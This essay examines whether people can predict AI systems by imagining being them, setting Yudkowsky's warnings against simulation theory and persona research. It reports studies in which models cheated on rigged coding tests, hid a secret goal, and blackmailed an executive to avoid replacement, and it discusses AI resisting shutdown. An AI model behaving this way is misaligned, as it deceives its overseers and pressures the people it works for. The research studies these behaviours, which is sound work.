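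In a second stage, called post-training, developers reinforce responses that are helpful and accurate. On this account, post-training mostly refines one persona, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. Other writers had been discussing the idea since 2022, and Marks and colleagues don't claim to have invented it. They think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with Linda and David. If they are right, someone who puts themselves in Claude's place is imagining a character, and that character may be quite humanlike even if the network that produces it isn't.

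Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, had already shown that a language model can reproduce human patterns of choice with a little extra training. The persona account also tries to explain why training a model to do one thing changes what it does elsewhere. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests. The model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, although its training examples were only about code. This is easier to explain if the training made a certain kind of character more likely, rather than just teaching a bad coding habit, because someone who slips security holes into other people's programs may well be malicious in other ways.

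When researchers changed the training prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the model didn't become malicious in other ways. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. Asking "What sort of person would do this?" gives the right answer in both cases. However, Marks and colleagues were explaining results that others had already published rather than predicting them.

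Researchers also found evidence inside OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a pattern of activity they named the "toxic persona" feature. It occurs when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters, and it is stronger in versions of the model that have turned malicious. The researchers could make the model behave worse by strengthening the feature, or better by weakening it. So the model seems to use some of the same internal patterns for the Assistant as for the people in its training text. Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may be better at finding such shared patterns than at finding new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

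Some characters in the training text aren't human. Marks and colleagues wrote the first sentence of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, about hiding a secret goal, and let the model continue. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's post-training would have encouraged this, and think it was drawing on stories about dangerous AI. Someone who imagined having a secret goal would be unlikely to guess paperclips unless they had read Yudkowsky. Knowing what people have written about AI helps to predict this answer, and that knowledge is a piece of theory.

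### How a model adds 36 and 59

A model that writes like a person may still produce its answers in a very different way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces some of the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to add two numbers. To add 36 and 59, one group of the network's components estimates that the answer is around 92, while another group works out the last digit, using the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

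When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it gave the method children learn at school: it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This matches what people write when they explain a sum, but the network had reached 95 by a different method. A revised version of *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes the network's method as distinct from both human methods and the tidier ones found in small models trained only on arithmetic.

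Other language models use stranger methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. A point's height increases with the number, while its angle repeats at regular intervals. The models add by turning one point through an angle that depends on the other number, much as you could turn a clock's hour hand to find the time nine hours from now.

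People may still be able to use their own minds to predict such a model. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 will correctly predict that Claude will answer 95. They will also predict how Claude will explain its answer, because they would explain it the same way. Their only mistake will be about how the network computes the sum. In the earlier notation, two minds can have the same D while working through quite different steps.

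Yudkowsky's condition that predictor and target must work alike can therefore mean that they must give the same results, which a language model can do for many questions, or that they must use the same steps, which it often does not. A correct prediction requires only the same results, but shared steps give a reason to trust the method on cases nobody has tried. Two children who both carry the 1 should agree on sums that neither has seen, whereas someone who knows only that a model gets two-digit sums right would have to test it on longer ones.

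In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to predict human language need not make it think like a human. The arithmetic and the earlier example of drunkenness both fit this claim well. Marks and colleagues could accept this, because an author needn't resemble the characters they write. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how much an AI's behavior depends on the character and how much it depends on the unfamiliar system that produces the character.

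### What a model will say

If people can predict a language model by putting themselves in its place, they should do best at predicting its words, because the model learned from what people write. Even its mistakes can sound human. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver the products in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. A shopkeeper might say the same, and the persona account explains why a model with no body would say it too.

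But the method can also fail on very simple questions. Marks and colleagues report that when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it checked the sum in its private reasoning and concluded that it was correct. It then began its answer by saying the sum was incorrect, contradicted itself in the next line, and apologised for the confusion. If you imagine having just checked the sum and wanting to answer truthfully, you will predict that the model says yes. Knowing more about the model's apparent beliefs wouldn't help, because its reasoning already contained the right answer.

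Marks and colleagues trace the mistake to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about basic arithmetic. They suggest that the model was trying to portray an Assistant who is knowledgeable but also tends to say no to such questions, like an actor who has received contradictory directions. They attribute other odd failures, such as miscounting the letter R in "strawberry", to limits of the network that spoil its portrayal of the character. This may be right, but if every unhumanlike answer counts as a failed attempt to act like a human, it is hard to find one that would count against the theory. The theory also doesn't help anyone predict when the next failure will occur.

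Currie (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*. She considers three accounts of empathy: sharing someone's feelings, understanding what they value in the particular way they value it, and understanding their beliefs. She argues that ChatGPT has no feelings, values or beliefs, and so no point of view for anyone to take up. On her account, people who think they have found one are projecting their own.

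Currie's argument about beliefs doesn't depend on what ChatGPT is made of. She borrows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's point that to really believe your children's happiness matters more than their grades, you have to live that way as well as say it. ChatGPT may describe a woman as a feminist every time someone asks, but Currie argues that this doesn't affect what else it is ready to do. If a friend believes you when you say that women on Mars are treated unfairly, you can expect the friend to treat a Martian colleague differently, but Currie thinks you can't expect anything similar of ChatGPT.

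She may be right about understanding, but Yudkowsky uses "empathy" only for prediction. A person who imagines a point of view that isn't there could still predict the next reply correctly. Currie also accepts that we can imagine what a character in a novel wants, because the author has given the character traits and desires. Marks and colleagues think developers give the Assistant traits and desires in much the same way during post-training. If so, her case against empathising with the network doesn't settle whether people can usefully imagine being the Assistant.

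Her argument also relies partly on the claim that ChatGPT only tracks which words tend to occur together. That doesn't fit the research on addition very well, because a network that estimates the size of a sum and separately works out its last digit is doing more than tracking words. This doesn't show that the network believes or feels anything.

### What it will do in a long task

A study of emotions provides the clearest case where putting oneself in a model's place works. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded which patterns of internal activity went with each emotion. In one test of whether the patterns depended on meaning as well as on particular words, they changed the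 dose of the painkiller Tylenol that a user reported taking and left the rest of the message nearly unchanged. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger and the one for "calm" grew weaker.

They also gave the model programming tasks that nobody could do honestly. In one, it had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers and pass a test with an unrealistic time limit. The pattern for "desperate" grew stronger after each failed attempt. It peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests but give wrong answers for other lists, and it faded once the code passed the tests.

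If you sat a rigged exam, failed it several times, and then noticed a way to cheat, you would probably expect the temptation to grow with each failure. The model's "desperate" pattern grew in roughly this way. Sofroniew and colleagues checked that the pattern contributed to the cheating by changing its strength artificially. Across seven such tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when they weakened the pattern and about 70% when they strengthened it. Strengthening the "calm" pattern reduced cheating, and weakening it increased cheating.

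Another of their experiments resembles Yudkowsky's example of the furious acquaintance. An early version of the same model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced, and learned from company emails that the executive responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs. When the researchers moderately strengthened the pattern for anger, it blackmailed him more often. When they strengthened it a lot, the model told the whole company about the affair, as an enraged person might, which hurt the executive but destroyed its own leverage.

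These predictions are good about direction but poor about amounts. Without interference, the model cheated on the list-adding task 30% of the time, so someone who confidently expected it to cheat would usually have been wrong. Anna has the same problem when somebody insults Frank and she doesn't know how easily he loses his temper.

The study also found differences that would mislead anyone who relied on their own experience. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern in the list-adding task, the model cheated, but its written reasoning looked composed and methodical. An observer who had only the text would have imagined being calm rather than desperate. The researchers also found no lasting pattern of activity that amounted to the Assistant's mood. The patterns followed whatever emotion was relevant at that point in the text, including the emotions of characters in a story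 the model was writing. The model could keep track of a mood by looking back at earlier text, but it needn't stay in a bad mood for hours as a person might.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, concludes that anthropomorphic reasoning is essential to understanding how language models behave. That is a strong conclusion for a company to draw from research on its own product. The experiments support some use of human analogy, but the researchers found the hidden desperation by measuring it. They also say that the mechanisms may be quite different from the brain's. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, calls it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations can teach us anything about those of biological brains.

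### What it aims at

An AI's goals matter most for Yudkowsky's argument about risk, and they are the hardest thing to predict by imagining being the AI. If all of a model's goals belong to the Assistant, the character it plays, then someone who understands the character also understands the goals. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether they do. One extreme view is that the network is like a shoggoth, an alien creature from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and has inscrutable goals of its own. The opposite view is that the network is like a computer's operating system, which runs the character but has no goals of its own.

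In an intermediate case, imagining the character could fail even if the network has no alien goals. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, but it could also learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, Bob is honest when he says he doesn't know, and Alice is never asked. The user is misled, but someone who imagined being either character would find no wish to deceive.

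One experiment suggests that preferences can affect more than the Assistant's own words. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. On heads, the user would ask a question about dice, and on tails, the user would ask for a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message, so it was predicting the flip rather than choosing a task. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the same network before post-training gave each outcome a probability of around 50%. Perhaps the network itself has acquired preferences, or perhaps the Assistant's preferences affect what the network writes for other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think the result decides between these views.

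In an essay on AI as a new kind of "Other", Joe Carlsmith warns against trusting an AI's humanlike manner. His example is Timothy Treadwell, an activist who spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska before one killed and ate him. A man who helped clean up the site said that Treadwell had acted as if the bears were people in bear costumes. Carlsmith reverses the image for AI, writing that "the AIs will be wearing human costumes". Developers train AIs to seem human, and the AIs may also have incentives to seem more human than they are.

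Treadwell could see that he was looking at a bear, but an AI that talks like a friend doesn't remind people that it isn't human. Still, Carlsmith doesn't conclude that there is nothing behind the humanlike behavior, and he dislikes descriptions of AI as "just" statistics or software. He expects advanced AIs to be neither spreadsheets nor bears nor humans. His warning against confident predictions of any kind leaves open which human expectations would turn out to be right.

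Yudkowsky and Soares are more definite, arguing that developers can't count on an AI to want what its training rewarded. Natural selection favoured humans who sought out energy-rich food, but humans later invented sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, rewarding a model for friendly answers might give it aims that happen to produce friendly answers during training but something else later. The human text it learned from would explain its manner but wouldn't reveal these aims.

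Marks and colleagues have a partial answer. A model can already simulate people with goals by the time post-training starts, and they think training can more easily adapt this ability than create new goals from nothing. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones to different uses in different animals. If the comparison holds, a badly trained model might still have recognisably human motives, such as ambition or resentment, and people would be right to worry about some of the motives that Yudkowsky told them not to expect.

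This answer depends on post-training staying fairly limited. Some networks have learned chess and Go by trial and error, without any human games, and they play better than any person. There is no character to imagine in such a network. An observer would predict its moves better by assuming that it is a rational agent trying to win, and working out the best move. Marks and colleagues expect developers to do much more post-training in future, which could give language models goals that don't come from any persona. They had not noticed the persona account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuitive impression. They think this might change if developers train models for work unlike anything people do, such as directly operating hundreds of factories at once.

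## Whether the argument needs simulation theory

Yudkowsky's texts could assert simulation theory even if his warning about AI would be just as good without it. His explanation of why people keep making the mistake might need simulation theory even if the warning doesn't.

### What the wording asserts

The wording is hard to read as anything but simulation theory. The encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory* gives "empathy" as another name for simulation, and explains it as imaginatively putting oneself in the other person's shoes. Yudkowsky uses both expressions in the 2006 draft. Three years before *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Saxe used the same metaphor as Yudkowsky, describing her opponents' view as one on which the observer's mind is a "black box". She called this view pure simulation, to distinguish it from versions that leave room for theory.

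A defender could reply that Yudkowsky was only loosely describing what it is like to think about other people. He was writing for a general audience, and he wasn't consistent. The draft also warns that each step in our reasoning about other minds "may be contaminated by assumptions so ordinary in human experience" that we don't notice them, which sounds more like using a theory than imitating another mind.

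This defence is reasonable for the draft, where he was mostly trying to stop people from trusting their first guesses about AI. It doesn't work for the later posts. In *Sympathetic Minds* he says that the only way to simulate a brain is "by forcing a similar brain to behave similarly". He argues for this from the complexity of brains, which he wouldn't need to do if he meant it as a figure of speech.

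Some texts that we might expect to mention simulation theory don't. LessWrong's entry on anthropomorphism doesn't name it, although the entry attributes the error to empathic inference and says that asking what you would do yourself is often a good way to predict humans. The versions in the edit history of *Empathic inference* don't name it either.

Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a book chapter, opens with the same warning as the draft. Its reference list still includes Barrett and Keil's experiment and Tooby and Cosmides on psychic unity, but not Gordon, Heal or Goldman. The philosopher Colin Allen, who has written about animal minds and the ethics of machines, was well placed to notice the resemblance to simulation theory, but his short commentary on the chapter doesn't discuss empathy or anthropomorphism.

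Allen complains that Yudkowsky's advice is too general to use. Yudkowsky warns against giving an AI the wrong target and against assuming that a system will work in untested conditions. Allen finds little wrong with either warning but compares them to a stockbroker's "buy low, sell high". He points out that Yudkowsky cites nothing published after 2004, although others had since proposed specific designs for well-behaved machines. He also argues that engineers, like evolution, modify inherited designs, so the risks may depend on whether advanced AI develops from driverless cars or from military robots.

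Allen's silence about simulation proves little, since he had other things to criticise. But the warning about untested conditions applies to people as well as machines. Evolution and experience have tested human mindreading on humans, so anyone who uses it on an AI is using it where it has hardly been tested. The warning can therefore be stated without saying how mindreading works.

### Replacing the mechanism premise

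To check whether the warning really is independent of simulation theory, one can replace the mechanism premise and see whether the conclusion still follows. If theory-theorists are right, the argument becomes:

1. People predict one another by applying a theory of minds that they learned from humans or that evolved for dealing with humans.
2. Human minds share their complex machinery, so one theory works for nearly everybody.
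3. The theory is reliable only for minds that follow its laws.
4. People apply it automatically to anything they take to be a mind.
5. An AI need not follow those laws.

People will credit AI systems with human motives without good grounds whether they understand other minds by simulating them or by applying a theory. Suppose a woman hears that an AI's operators plan to switch it off. If she simulates the AI, she imagines hearing the news herself, feels dread, and expects the AI to resist. If she uses a theory, she applies a law that people try hard to stay alive, and expects the same thing. Either way, she hasn't learned anything about the AI. The AI might still resist, because it can't finish its task once it is off, but then it might stop resisting if another system took over the task.

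The same point holds for any method of prediction. Call the method P. Its success with people shows that, at least roughly,

P(b, d) = D_human(b, d)

P will be right about the AI only if P(b, d) also equals D_AI(b, d), and P's success at predicting people is a reason to expect this only if the AI decides as a human would in that case. P could be a decision-making system running offline, a set of tacit laws, or a very large table of what people have done. Yudkowsky's 2001 book already more or less contains this version of the argument, since it has every premise except the mechanism premise.

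The replacement does raise a new question about the overextension premise, because a theory can include limits on where it applies. Someone could know "people fear death" as a law about people and never apply it to a machine, so a theory-theorist has to explain why we forget the restriction. Saxe's comparison with everyday physics suggests an answer. Our ideas about motion work well enough for falling apples and swerving bicycles, and when we apply them to a spiral waterslide, we get no warning that they have stopped working.

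Simulation theorists also need to explain why people would use their own minds to model a machine, since being able to do so doesn't mean they will. Medical Xpress (2008) reports a study suggesting that the part of the brain we use for introspection also helps us understand other people, but mainly those we see as similar to ourselves. For others, we may rely on general knowledge. If so, people who regard AI as alien may not simulate it at all. They would instead rely on what they know about minds, which is mostly about human minds. Yudkowsky's warning would still apply to them, but only because it doesn't depend on simulation.

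The warning also holds if people combine the two methods. Stich and Nichols describe one possible combination, in which people simulate what someone will infer but use a theory to predict what that person will decide. Suppose an AI running a warehouse reads an email saying that its replacement will be installed on Monday. An observer simulates the AI's inference and concludes that it will expect to be switched off that day. The observer is probably right, because almost any competent reasoner would infer this from the email. The observer then predicts sabotage by applying a law about how people behave when they are about to lose their jobs. Nothing supports applying that law to an AI, even if the first step was right.

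### The claims that need simulation

Some of Yudkowsky's other claims depend on simulation theory. He claims that people can make sense of another brain only by getting their own to imitate it, which is false if they use a theory even part of the time. His argument from complexity doesn't rule out their using a theory, because it overlooks simple theories about beliefs and desires.

It also leaves out what Nichols and colleagues call information-based simulation. A computer can use equations for wind, moisture and tree density to predict how long a forest fire in Yellowstone will take to reach the surrounding towns. This simulation depends entirely on stored information about fires. Nichols and colleagues say virtually nobody denies that people can do something similar in their heads. A person could predict an AI this way from information about its design, without pretending to be the AI.

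Yudkowsky's claim that people can't grasp feelings they have never had also needs simulation, but whether it is true depends on what "grasp" means. People born unable to feel pain or see can often predict what others will do, so he is wrong if he means prediction. He has a better case if he means knowing what the feeling is like. The thesis *Understanding Other Conscious Minds* argues that people can attribute experiences to others by theorising or by simulating, but that simulation represents those experiences better and gives a deeper understanding of them. This could be true without affecting the warning about AI, which is about what AI systems will do.

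Simulation also gives Yudkowsky a better explanation of why people have opinions about so many things an AI might do. The draft says that anthropomorphism will keep producing predictions even when people know only that something is an "intelligence". Heal argues that ignorance doesn't stop a simulator from reaching a prediction, and Stich and Nichols agree. If you can imagine being the AI, you can ask yourself what it will do about anything, whereas a theory can only answer questions it covers.

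Theory-theorists can partly explain this too, because predictors can fill gaps in a theory with their own beliefs. Stich and Nichols, writing in the 1990s, imagine Nichols working out who Stich would think was president if Bill Clinton died. Nichols can't work this out from his theory of reasoning unless he knows whether Stich believes that Al Gore is vice president. They have never discussed it, so Nichols assumes that Stich shares his own belief. Someone could fill in an AI's beliefs in the same way without running their own decision process. But it is less clear that people would also fill in its motives from their own.

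### Whether people can stop at will

In *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky says that people can't stop anthropomorphizing just by deciding not to think like a human. Simulation would explain this well, since people have only one brain to think with. But a theory can be just as hard to override if, as Nichols and colleagues allow, it is stored in a Fodorian module. Knowledge of grammar seems to work this way. An English speaker can't decide to hear "the cat the sat mat on" as a normal sentence.

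Experts don't seem to escape the habit either. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) describe anthropomorphism as automatic and unconscious even in people with advanced technical expertise. They analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms were common and becoming more so. This is evidence of how researchers write, which isn't quite the same as how they predict. A researcher may write that a model "knows" something because a more literal description would be longer. The terms also don't show whether the habit comes from simulation or theory.

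Yudkowsky's *Anthropomorphic Optimism* gives another explanation that doesn't need simulation, so a theory-theorist could accept it too. He thinks our ancestors did better if they could persuade the tribe that executing a hated rival was in everyone's interest. People argue more persuasively for things they believe, so humans evolved an instinct to believe that other people's goals require whatever they themselves want. This would explain why someone who hears that an AI won't think like them keeps their conclusion about what it will do and finds a new argument for it.

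The habit may therefore be as hard to break if it comes from an inborn module as if it comes from simulation. If people instead revise their theories of other minds as scientists do, they should be able to learn that AI is an exception.

### An ambitious person and a placid one

The theories do predict different mistakes. Suppose researchers ask an ambitious person and a placid one whether an AI that runs a city's water supply would try to take over the electricity grid as well. If both simulate the AI and know nothing about its goals, only the ambitious person should expect it to go after the grid. If they apply the same folk theory instead, they should give similar answers.

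Gordon would object to calling this projection, since he doesn't think simulation is an inference from oneself to others. But he also thinks people adjust only when they have a reason to, so his version should produce the same difference between the two answers.

| | Pure simulation | Shared folk theory | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious and placid people | Different answers | Similar answers | Some difference |
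| A placid person who thinks most people want power | Expects the AI to leave the grid alone | Expects it to take over the grid | Could go either way |
| Someone who puts off dull work but thinks rational beings don't | Expects the AI to put it off too | Expects it to start at once | Could go either way |

The last row comes from Saxe's point that people expect others to be more rational than they are. A folk theory might therefore make an AI seem too logical, which is also how films tend to show it. A folk theory can also be too cynical, like the one husbands and wives in Kruger and Gilovich's study seemed to apply to each other.

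To test this, researchers could measure how much each participant wants power, m, preferably weeks earlier and partly from what they have done, such as running for office. They would then ask how much the participant thinks most people want power, h, and how likely the AI is to seek it, a. Then they could fit the equation

a = c + βm + γh

where c is a constant. If people simulate, β should be large, and if they use a theory about people in general, γ should be. They need to measure both m and h because ambitious people may think that everyone is ambitious. In that case their answers about the AI would go with their own ambition even if they were only using a theory. A hybrid theorist would expect both β and γ to be above zero.

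Half the participants should also learn the AI's goal, for example that its sole aim is to keep the reservoirs full. A careful simulator would then replace their own ambition with this goal, so β should fall. If β doesn't fall, people may have failed to set their own wishes aside. Or ambitious people may decide differently from placid ones even with the same goal, because they see more control as the obvious way to get anything done.

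*Two Mechanisms for Simulating Other Minds* separates mirroring, in which someone shares another person's current state, from self-projection, in which they imagine themselves in that person's situation. This experiment would test self-projection, because participants wouldn't see the AI express any feeling they could mirror. Epley and colleagues' study of believers and God had a similar aim, but it compared opinions rather than motives.

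The study reported by Medical Xpress suggests that people will project more onto an AI they see as similar to themselves, so researchers should also ask participants how similar they think the AI is to them. If β were high only among people who see the AI as like them, that would cast doubt on the self-modelling version of the overextension premise, because Yudkowsky holds that people put themselves in the AI's shoes even when they consciously believe it is nothing like a human.

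### Correcting the mistake

The choice of theory also affects how to correct people's mistakes. A theory-theorist can try to teach people better laws, or teach them that the laws they already use apply only to humans.

If people simulate, learning more about an AI will correct only the inputs to the simulation. They can't replace their own decision-making system, so it seems they would have to stop simulating AI altogether.

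Heal found a gap in this reasoning, which Stich and Nichols acknowledged. They had argued that beliefs about psychology make no difference to a prediction that comes from simulation. Heal replied that a predictor's beliefs can change the result in several ways, including by leading the predictor to reject it. Suppose an acquaintance is offered a job, and you imagine yourself in his place and conclude that he will turn it down. If a friend who knows him well thinks he will accept, you may trust the friend's prediction instead. Similarly, you could imagine being an AI, predict that it will take revenge, and then reject that prediction because you know something about how it works. You can still simulate, but you need some theory of AI to know when to ignore the result.

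Beliefs can also affect a simulation while it is running. Stich and Nichols imagine a predictor who is livid because she wrongly thinks somebody has erased all her computer files. Her anger may affect her simulated decisions as well as her real ones, so she may expect an angry response from somebody who is calm. Waiting until she calms down would probably improve her forecast of what an AI will do, whether or not simulation theory is true.

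In the draft, Yudkowsky advises studying evolutionary biology, "preferably evolutionary biology with math". The mathematics lets biologists work out when restraint can spread through a population without imagining what they would do in evolution's place. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, he doubts that biologists would have stopped anthropomorphising evolution without overwhelming experimental evidence and clear mathematics. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, on Read the Sequences, gives more of the credit to observations that predators didn't restrain their breeding and that their populations do crash. Either way, he accepts that people can learn to predict something without using their own brains as a model of it.

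This doesn't strictly contradict his claim that imitation is the only way to understand another brain, because evolution follows much simpler rules than a brain does. But an AI might be as complicated as a brain, and in *Humans in Funny Suits* he says that unraveling something so complicated and unlike us would take "scientific lifetimes". On his view, studying biology may teach people to distrust their first guess about an AI without giving them a better one. A theory-theorist can be more hopeful. If people already understand each other by theory, they don't need a brain like the AI's to understand it, and they can improve their theory of AI as researchers learn more.

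In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky also suggests a way to see yourself as a mind without sympathy would, which is to imagine that you are a machine with levers, "Just a woodsaw or something". Some levers make the machine produce coins, another might make it fire a bullet, and the user has to pull them in the right order. He says the machine shouldn't have a human shape, because we have instincts for human shapes. Readers still have to use their imagination, but they can't find out what the levers do by asking what they themselves would do if someone pulled one. They need information about the machine, which means they need a theory.
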